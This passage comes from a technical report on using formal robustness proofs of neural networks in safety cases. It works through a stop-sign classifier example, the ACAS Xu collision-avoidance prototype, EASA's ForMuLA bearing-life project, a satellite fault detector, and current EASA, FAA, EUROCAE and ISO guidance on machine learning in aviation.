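3. **Classifier requirement:** in daylight, camera noise changes the answer for at most 1% of the stop signs that the classifier otherwise recognises.
4. **Claim from the proofs:** for these 1,300 inputs, noise up to ε does not change the answer "stop".

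The proofs fully support the last claim but only partly support the third, because they cover 72% of the recognised signs and the requirement is 99%. The developer can test the other 500 images with random noise, which gives weaker evidence but may be enough for non-adversarial noise. A statistical argument must then extend the result from these images to new ones. The system requirement needs further evidence about missed signs, bad weather and the other parts of the system.

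The fragment also needs these supporting parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | One network file, software version and processor; one camera model; UK stop signs in daylight |
| Assumptions | Noise at the classifier's input stays within 8 steps; nothing else in the picture changes; the labels are right; a change this small leaves a stop sign a stop sign |
| Evidence | The 1,300 proofs; the verifier's version and settings; noise measurements; the 350 counterexamples and 150 undecided images; the random-noise tests |

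Several findings would defeat the argument. Some concern the evidence itself, such as a bug in the verifier or a difference in arithmetic. Bloomfield and colleagues found another example in the source code of YOLO, a widely used object detector, where unchecked memory operations could cause the program to load incorrect but plausible weights. Comparing the stored network file with the verified one would not reveal this error, because it arises when the program loads the file.

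Other defeaters undermine the inference from camera noise to the classifier's answer, even though the proofs remain valid. In the AMLAS example, software adjusts the light level and resizes the picture before any network analyses it. If the adjustment doubles the contrast, a disturbance of 6 steps at the sensor becomes 12 steps at the classifier, which is outside the region the proofs cover.

A more serious problem is that the noise also reaches the stage that finds the sign. If it moves the edge of the crop by a single pixel, the classifier can receive an image far outside the verified region, even though the noise never exceeded 8 steps. To address this defeater, the developer would have to verify both stages together, or show by testing that the noise doesn't move the crop or that small shifts don't cause misclassification.

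A recording from the road could also rebut the claim directly. If the car is standing still in daylight in front of a sign from the list and the classifier's answer switches between "stop" and "give way", at least one assumption is false.

An overstated version of the argument uses the same proofs:

| | Supported version | Overstated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Noise up to ε does not change the answer for these inputs | "The classifier is verified as robust, so the car recognises stop signs safely" |
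| Inputs | 1,300 listed images | All stop signs |
| Disturbance | At most 8 steps in each value | Noise, weather and attacks |
| Unproved images | Lists all 700, including 200 misclassified ones | Omits them |
| Rest of the system | Other claims cover finding the sign and braking | Treats the classifier as the whole system |

The overstated version is easy to write by accident because it is consistent with the verifier's output. An assessor can detect the overstatement by asking which images, changes and network "robust" refers to.

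### Assessing confidence in the evidence

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, offer a more systematic way to question such evidence. They mark the points in an argument where a link needs its own justification. For performance evidence, the link is an implication: if a measurement on a sample reaches its target, then the network meets its safety guarantee with the required probability across all permitted inputs. They test this implication with four criteria, which they apply to an early method for verifying local robustness:

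| Criterion | Assessment by Burton and colleagues | Consequence for the stop-sign fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to discover faults | Limited to the chosen kind of perturbation | Can reveal sensitivity to noise, but not to fog |
| Relevance of the measurement | Unclear link to the required performance | No formula turns 1,300 proofs into a rate of missed signs |
| Representative sample | Exhaustive within a region, but dependent on the chosen images | The 2,000 images must resemble daylight use |
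| Extrapolation | No clear method for the whole input domain | New images need a statistical argument |

Ordinary test sets are not much stronger evidence. Burton and colleagues note that they reveal little about robustness and may share the biases of the training data. Using a pedestrian detector and 383 street images, the researchers selected ten internal features that responded mainly to the lower half of the body. These features were active for 80–85% of pedestrians, but for only 5–25% after the researchers masked the lower half. The experiment does not show how many people the detector then missed, but it suggests a weakness when something such as a pushchair hides a person's legs. Neither a pass rate nor a proof about small changes would reveal this weakness. Burton and colleagues therefore look for combinations of evidence whose weaknesses differ.

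In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose a way to organise the remaining doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) summarises it as three perspectives that the assessor takes. In the positive perspective, the assessor judges whether the argument is sound and may attach subjective probabilities to its claims. In the negative one, the assessor searches for defeaters and tries to resolve them. In the residual one, the assessor considers the defeaters that remain, which somebody must explicitly accept before the case is complete. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), the method also includes building counter-cases, which are arguments for the opposite conclusion, to reduce confirmation bias. For the stop-sign fragment, a counter-case would be an argument that daylight noise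 does change the car's reading of a sign. Building one should reveal defects such as the moving crop.

One proposal writes confidence as the number of resolved defeaters out of the number identified, so nine out of ten becomes 9|10. But nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and the score doesn't show which ones remain. The defeater left open at 9|10 could be an untested software update, which an afternoon of testing may settle, or the moving crop, in which case the proofs may have no bearing on the car's behaviour. A team that never searched for defeaters could also report a full score of 1|1 after resolving the only one it had identified.

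*Assurance 2.0* avoids part of this problem by relating confidence to the severity of the defeaters as well as their number, but it gives no formula for doing so. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the "calculus of confidence" a research topic and predicts that assessors will often just judge whether the remaining doubt is small enough for confidence to be "adequate".

Classifying the remaining doubts can at least help decide who should deal with them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes doubts about the evidence, doubts about reasoning that is logically valid but unsound in the context of use, and doubts about the outside world. In the stop-sign fragment, a suspected verifier bug is a doubt about the evidence, which a second, independent verifier could reduce. The moving crop is a fault in the reasoning, and more proofs of the same kind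 would not help. The possibility that the camera grows noisier with age is a doubt about the outside world. No analysis before deployment can exclude it, so the operator has to keep measuring the noise and withdraw the claim if the noise exceeds 8 steps.

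## What has been verified in aviation and space, and what do regulators ask for?

A robustness proof is most useful in a safety case when the network has few inputs and engineers can specify what it should do. Some networks for aircraft and satellites meet both conditions, and researchers have verified several of them. Aviation authorities have begun to describe the evidence they expect for machine learning, including evidence about the effect of small disturbances to the inputs.

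### ACAS Xu: requirements for whole situations

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Engineers originally computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a large table. To save memory, researchers proposed replacing the table with 45 neural networks about a thousandth of its size. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, describe the design. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and five inputs:

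| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet (18.5 km) |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading | −180 to 180 degrees |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading | −180 to 180 degrees |
| Speed of the drone | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

Two further values determine which of the 45 networks runs: the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine settings). Each network is a classifier because it selects one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means no turn, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

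Katz and colleagues introduced the Reluplex method in 2017 and tested it on ten properties of these networks. One property requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone. "Directly ahead" is a range of values for the intruder's direction, and "moving towards the drone" is a range for its heading. With limits on distance and speed, these ranges form a box in five dimensions. The verifier tries to prove that the network gives acceptable advice everywhere in the box.

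A property like this avoids several problems that arise with photographs, where no set of pixel ranges describes a situation such as "a stop sign ahead". The property needs no labelled examples, because the right advice follows from the purpose of the system. Its limits are in feet and degrees, so nobody has to borrow an ε from earlier studies. A proof also covers encounters that no aircraft has recorded.

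When a network has only five inputs, a verifier can also divide its whole operating range into small boxes. Cutting each input's range into 100 parts gives 10 billion boxes, which would take a lot of work to check but is possible in principle. A small photograph has 3,072 values, and cutting the range of each into just two parts gives a number of boxes with 925 digits.

### From single answers to whole encounters

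Each of the ten properties is open-loop, meaning that it concerns a single run of a network. In flight, the system runs a network every second, the drone turns, and its new position determines the next input. A network could satisfy the property about an oncoming intruder by alternately advising left and right turns, while keeping the drone on an almost straight course towards the intruder. A closed-loop property covers this repeated interaction between the network and the aircraft.

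Bak and Tran tried to prove the most important closed-loop property, that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude. Aviation engineers call such an encounter a near mid-air collision, shortened to "collision" from here on. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. A real system faces worse conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

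Their method works backwards from a collision:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups by position, speed, heading and latest advice. The first attempt had 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier positions, speeds and headings to a grid and run the network once for each grid cell. Keep only the cells where its advice leads to the collision.
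4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If no cells remain, the collision cannot happen. If the aircraft in some cell are more than 60,760 feet apart, the system can start from a normal situation and end in a collision.

Rounding replaces the usual bounds on ReLUs with a finite number of ordinary runs of the network, so the method works for any type of network. But rounding also changes the system, so a "safe" result applies only if the product rounds its inputs in the same way. A collision is easier to confirm, because Bak and Tran could replay it with the original networks and no rounding. If it disappeared, they made the grid finer and searched again.

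The search usually found collisions in less than a minute, and they also occurred with the original networks. In one, the drone flies slowly, and even a turn that begins as soon as the intruder comes within range is too late. In a more worrying one, the intruder approaches from behind while the drone is already moving out of its path, and the system turns the drone back into that path.

Bak and Tran then looked for narrower operating ranges that they could prove safe:

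| Speeds, in feet per second | Result |
|---|---|
| Drone 1,000–1,200, any intruder speed | Safe with rounding, after 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes |
| Drone 950–1,000, any intruder speed | Collision in the original system, with the drone at 964 |
| Any drone speed, slow intruder | Collision in the original system, with the intruder at 390 |
| Drone exactly 200, intruder exactly 185 | Safe with rounding, after 61 seconds |

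The first of these proofs has little practical use for most drones, because 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner normally cruises. The analysis also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so a complete proof would have to cover the moments between checks. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to cover them.

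### Why testing and local proofs missed the collisions

Random simulation finds few of these collisions. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in which the aircraft had no vertical separation, and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. The fastest drone in any simulated collision was flying at 452 feet per second, compared with 964 in the backward search.

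An earlier evaluation of the networks also used 1.5 million simulated encounters, with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about one in 10,000. Such evaluations compare the number of collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the encounter where the intruder approaches from behind.

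The collision with the slow intruder shows a limit of local robustness proofs. A few seconds before impact, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The intruder is then almost directly behind the drone, and the angle to it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles describe practically the same position but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, so a proof for a small region around one would not cover the other. Bak and Tran consider the jump in angle a strong candidate for the root cause.

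In a safety case, proofs of the ten properties could support claims about individual pieces of advice. The replayed collisions rebut the higher-level claim that the system keeps aircraft apart, but do not contradict any valid proof. The collisions involve an early prototype, so they are not evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu. Researchers still use the prototype to compare verifiers, and Ladner and colleagues included it in the 2026 competition.

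Engineers at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, had similarly mixed results when they used the verifier Marabou to analyse Boeing's collision-avoidance network for a drone (Cofer, 2023, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*). The drone always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

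Collins supplemented verification with run-time assurance for this application. Its demonstration system predicts the paths of both aircraft, assesses the network's plan, and can switch to a plan from a conventional backup program. The scenarios included a deliberately defective network. With run-time assurance, much of the safety argument depends on the monitor and the backup instead of the network.

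### ForMuLA: an estimate of bearing life

In a joint project called ForMuLA, completed in April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins examined how formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of software and other systems, could help to approve machine learning. According to EASA, the project's example was a deep network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance.

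The network returns a number instead of a class, so it has no margin between classes to verify. A stability property limits how far the number can move:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ d

Suppose the network estimates 200 hours of remaining life, and a verifier proves that sensor errors within the stated limit can change the estimate by at most 10 hours. The maintenance team can allow for those errors by replacing the bearing 10 hours earlier. But the proof does not show that 200 hours was a good estimate.

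The project also checked robustness and monotonicity. Monotonicity roughly means that worsening readings should not lengthen the estimated life. It is closer to a real requirement than stability is, because it follows from how bearings wear out. Checking it can also reveal an error that no small disturbance would expose, such as a network whose estimate rises steadily as vibration gets worse.

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Collins team verified an estimator of this kind. Existing tools could not efficiently handle the requirements, which apply to all inputs, so the team replaced each one with a set of local properties, one for each point in the test data. The team then combined abstract interpretation, which calculates bounds on the network's possible outputs, with simulations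 that search for violations.

This makes verification practical, but it brings back the problem of inputs between the test points. Kirov and colleagues left it to future work to collect evidence that the local properties can stand in for the general requirement and to calculate how large the resulting error could be. Until someone does both, a safety case would need a separate statistical argument for new bearings.

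EASA concluded that formal methods can help developers assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of its certification objectives. In its announcement, EASA went further, calling some of the methods efficient means of compliance. It also found that the tools need more development before they can handle networks with many inputs. The project did not recommend any particular tool.

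### Which networks could come first

Cofer explains why conventional approval methods do not suit neural networks. Aviation engineers normally trace each part of a program to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. A network's weights do not correspond to individual requirements, and a few tests can exercise every neuron, so neither check would reveal unintended behaviour.

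Aviation engineers also assign each component a development assurance level, from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, to E, for failures with no effect on safety. Cofer suggests starting with two groups of networks. The first group is networks at level D, where a failure has only minor effects. Developers could test these as black boxes and document their data and basic design. The second group is simple networks with a few sensor inputs that have known limits. These could eventually reach even level A, but their developers would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data.

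The second group does not include networks that process images. Cofer considers perception the hardest task to verify because the networks are large and their requirements are hard to write. Complex networks cannot yet meet the objectives for higher assurance levels.

For simple networks, a proof can cover accuracy as well as stability. According to MathWorks, Collins has presented a method that divides the input range into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a limit in each. This is possible when the network approximates a function that engineers already know, such as a table of stored values. If every region passes, the proof covers every input in the range, so the developer doesn't need a statistical bound like 3/n there.

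### A fault detector for satellites

Satellites use spinning reaction wheels to change where they point. The wheels wear out, and a failure can end a mission. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) studied a program that looks for four types of wheel anomaly, labelled A to D, each with three levels of urgency.

The program first divides a record of the wheel's speed and friction into intervals and estimates the friction in each. For anomalies C and D, it summarises the changes in friction as two histograms. A separate neural network classifies each histogram as showing no anomaly of that type or one of the three levels of urgency. Each network has one hidden layer of ten ReLUs. On the validation data, the program detected every C and D anomaly, but it gave the wrong level to about 20% of the medium-urgency D anomalies.

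Longuet and colleagues asked experts in the field which disturbances mattered, rather than starting from a norm. They chose three kinds of random noise, a slow sensor drift, missing data and a change in the scale of the signal. These disturbances act on the original record, but Marabou can analyse only the network. The data processing between the record and the network is complex Python code that no available tool can verify.

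They therefore approximated the effect of the processing:

1. Apply the disturbance to a record ten times.
2. Turn each of the ten disturbed records into a histogram.
3. Note the lowest and highest value in each bar of the histogram. These limits form a box, which they call the envelope.
4. Ask Marabou whether any histogram in the envelope leads to a different class, with one query for each of the three other classes.

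Marabou is complete for small ReLU networks, so it gave a definite answer to every query. The uncertainty comes from the envelope, because ten disturbed copies may not include the most extreme one. An eleventh copy has up to a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside the range of any particular bar. The excess will probably be small, since using 100 copies instead of ten widened the envelope by only 2%, but it can still matter near a class boundary. The envelope can also contain histograms that no real record would produce, so some counterexamples may be false alarms.

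The robustness rate is the share of correctly classified records for which the whole envelope keeps the same class. It depended heavily on the type of disturbance:

| Disturbance | Effect on the robustness rate |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Much higher rate than for other noise of similar strength |
| Gaussian noise | Lower rate than for uniform noise |
| Poisson noise | Lowest rate of the three kinds of noise |
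| Slow sensor drift | No radical change |
| Missing data, from 0.1% to 50% | No radical change for most classes |
| Change of scale | Large fall above 2% |

The strongest noise tested had a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels, or about 1.8% of the size of the signal. Beyond that level, the classifier was never robust. A safety case would therefore need measurements of the noise in the satellite's signals. The proofs may be relevant if the noise is typically 0.1% of the size of the signal, but they would offer no support at 3%.

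Some changes of class are less serious than others. If noise changes the urgency from level 1 to level 2, the ground station still receives a warning. Longuet and colleagues recalculated the rates so that only a missed anomaly or a false alarm counted as a failure. All the results improved, and the networks were quite robust to a change of scale, but strong Poisson noise could still cause a missed anomaly for up to 100% of the records. This distinction is easy to add to a proof, and it makes the property match the hazard much more closely.

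The researchers also looked for larger regions in which the network always gives the same answer. For the lowest urgency level of anomaly C, the region contains every histogram whose bars stay within set limits and whose weighted sum is between 1.32 and 1.83. Marabou proved that the network assigns this level to all of them. The region includes all but 11% of the correctly classified examples of this level. Similar regions include every example of the highest level and all but 1.3% of the sampled histograms without anomaly C. The researchers found no suitable regions for the medium level of C or for any class of anomaly D.

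These regions could add more to a safety argument than the robustness rates, because they don't depend on ten random copies. The satellite could also check the conditions for each new histogram with very little computing. When a histogram meets them, the predicted class is guaranteed for that histogram and for any disturbed version that also meets them. The proof doesn't cover the data processing, so an error there could produce the wrong histogram and lead to a wrong answer that is still certified.

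### What each project contributes

The three main projects support different kinds of claim:

| | ACAS Xu prototype | ForMuLA | Satellite fault detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's task | Choose one of five pieces of advice | Estimate remaining bearing life | Choose one of four classes |
| Source of the requirement | Purpose of the system and aircraft motion | Expected response to sensor readings | Disturbances chosen by experts |
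| Strongest finding | Collisions that occur in the original system | Formal methods can support several objectives | Regions where the class is certain |
| Main missing link | Safety without rounding and with imperfect conditions | Inputs between the test points | The data processing before the network |

Small networks avoid many of the computing problems, but each project still had to simplify something outside the network. The ACAS Xu project simplified the aircraft's flight, and the satellite project simplified the processing of sensor data. A safety case has to justify those simplifications separately.

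### Stability and robustness in EASA's guidance

EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them and describes objectives that a developer should expect to meet, but it is not yet a binding rule.

EASA and researchers use "robustness" differently, which can cause confusion. EASA uses "stability" for the network's response to small fluctuations in its input, such as sensor noise, which is close to what researchers call local robustness. It uses "robustness" for behaviour in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog, and for inputs outside the intended domain. Proof that an image classifier withstands changes of 8/255 is therefore evidence about stability in EASA's sense, but hardly any evidence about robustness.

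The most relevant objectives are:

| Objective | What the developer should do | Possible use of a robustness proof |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Set acceptable levels of stability and robustness before training | Provides a measurable target |
| LM-11 | Analyse how changes in the training process affect the result | Compare proofs for networks with different random seeds |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained network's stability throughout its operating domain | Direct evidence, but only around the verified inputs |
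| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions | Finds counterexamples, and covers conditions that have a formula |
| IMP-06 | Show that conversion for the product has not harmed the network's properties | Repeat the proof for the converted network |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | Verify stability and robustness again for the implemented network | Valid if the proof covers the product's arithmetic |

Under LM-02, EASA expects the disturbance used to measure a network's stability to represent the conditions in which the network will operate. This addresses the complaint that the size of the region is arbitrary, since a radius borrowed from earlier research would not meet the expectation.

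LM-12 is harder to satisfy with local proofs because it covers both normal inputs and unusual ones at the edges of the domain, and under a later objective, LM-16, the developer should confirm that the stability checks cover the whole domain. A verifier might work through the whole input range of a network with five inputs, but for a network that takes camera images, the developer also needs a statistical argument for images outside the verified regions.

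EASA mentions formal methods under LM-13 and calls them promising, but notes that in the current state of research they appear "limited to local evaluations". It suggests using optimisation tools such as MILP solvers to find adversarial examples, which the developer can add to the training data. For this purpose, a failed proof is at least as useful as a successful one. After retraining, the developer has to repeat the earlier checks.

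EASA gives formal methods a stronger role under IMP-06, where it expects that specific verification methods, such as formal ones, will be necessary to show that conversion has preserved the network's properties. EASA also says that graphics processors need further guidance, because existing hardware rules do not address features such as unpredictable timing.

Other objectives concern matters that a local proof cannot address. Under LM-04, EASA asks for a numerical bound on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than during development. Bounds based on the network's complexity are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data. EASA therefore allows bounds from a large, separate test set, which have the same sampling problems as the 3/n bound. Under LM-09, EASA asks developers to measure ordinary performance on test data and feed the result back into the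 safety assessment.

### From guidance to rules

EASA is turning this guidance into regulation. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on the second issue of the concept paper. They call for a general framework that responds to the EU's AI Act, methods for complying with it, and adaptations for each branch of aviation.

The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared in November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it would classify systems by how much authority they have and set assurance requirements according to the possible effect on safety. A bearing-life estimator for ground crews would therefore need less evidence than a system that turns an aircraft.

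These specifications are still a proposal. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will connect the general framework to the existing rules for each branch of aviation.

EASA also released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 and accepted comments until August 12. The draft (EASA, 2026) extends the paper to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to aircraft functions that operate without a person present. Both additions make closed-loop evidence more important. A network that chooses a series of actions can cause an accident even if each action looks reasonable by itself.

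According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, the concept paper named several areas where research still had to find efficient and practical ways to meet the objectives, and EASA started MLEAP, its project on approving machine learning, to recommend methods and tools. MLEAP drew on ForMuLA. EASA lists the project's three test cases as speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection for maintenance, and ACAS Xu.

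### The industry standard, the FAA and ISO

Manufacturers and authorities are writing a joint standard under two names, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's page *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as a draft with a target publication date of December 31, 2026. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, should follow by June 2027.

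The publication date of *ARP6983 / ED-324* has already slipped. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) had planned to publish it in June 2026. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and a second was due in March 2026.

The 2025 draft covers only supervised networks that stop learning before they enter service. Developers must still carry out a conventional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard for components above level C, which rules out any component whose failure could be catastrophic. Even a perfect robustness proof would not remove that limit, because the limit depends on the consequences of failure.

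The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, in June 2026. The research was done between 2021 and 2024, so it predates much of the recent progress in verification. It assessed verification methods together with run-time assurance and plans for handling failures. The report's recommendations include new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on monitoring systems in operation. The report is therefore a basis for future rules, and following its recommendations is not enough to get an aircraft approved.

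The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, deals most directly with robustness proofs. It describes how to choose and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It can help a developer state a property precisely and document the verification. It is not specific to aviation, so the developer still has to decide which disturbances matter for the aircraft and how much robustness is enough. A presentation from EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023) shows that the project team was aligning EASA's definitions with the ISO/IEC 24029 series and considering empirical and statistical methods alongside formal ones.

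### Whether a proof is enough for approval

None of these authorities or standards bodies treats a robustness proof as sufficient on its own. In EASA's guidance, stability is one objective among dozens, and formal methods are one possible way to support it. The draft industry standard starts from a hazard assessment and also requires suitable data and adequate performance. The approach in the FAA report relies on monitoring and backup systems as well as verification.

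EASA gave other authorities similar advice in September 2026, at a conference of civil aviation directors from Asia and the Pacific. It recommended asking developers about a system's intended function, its operating limits, its data, the role of the human operator and monitoring after deployment (EASA, 2026). One question is whether the developer has verified the model's robustness, along with its performance and generalisation to new inputs. Another is how the evidence connects to the safety assessment. For the ACAS Xu prototype, proofs of the ten properties would help answer the verification question, but a developer would still have to explain the collisions.
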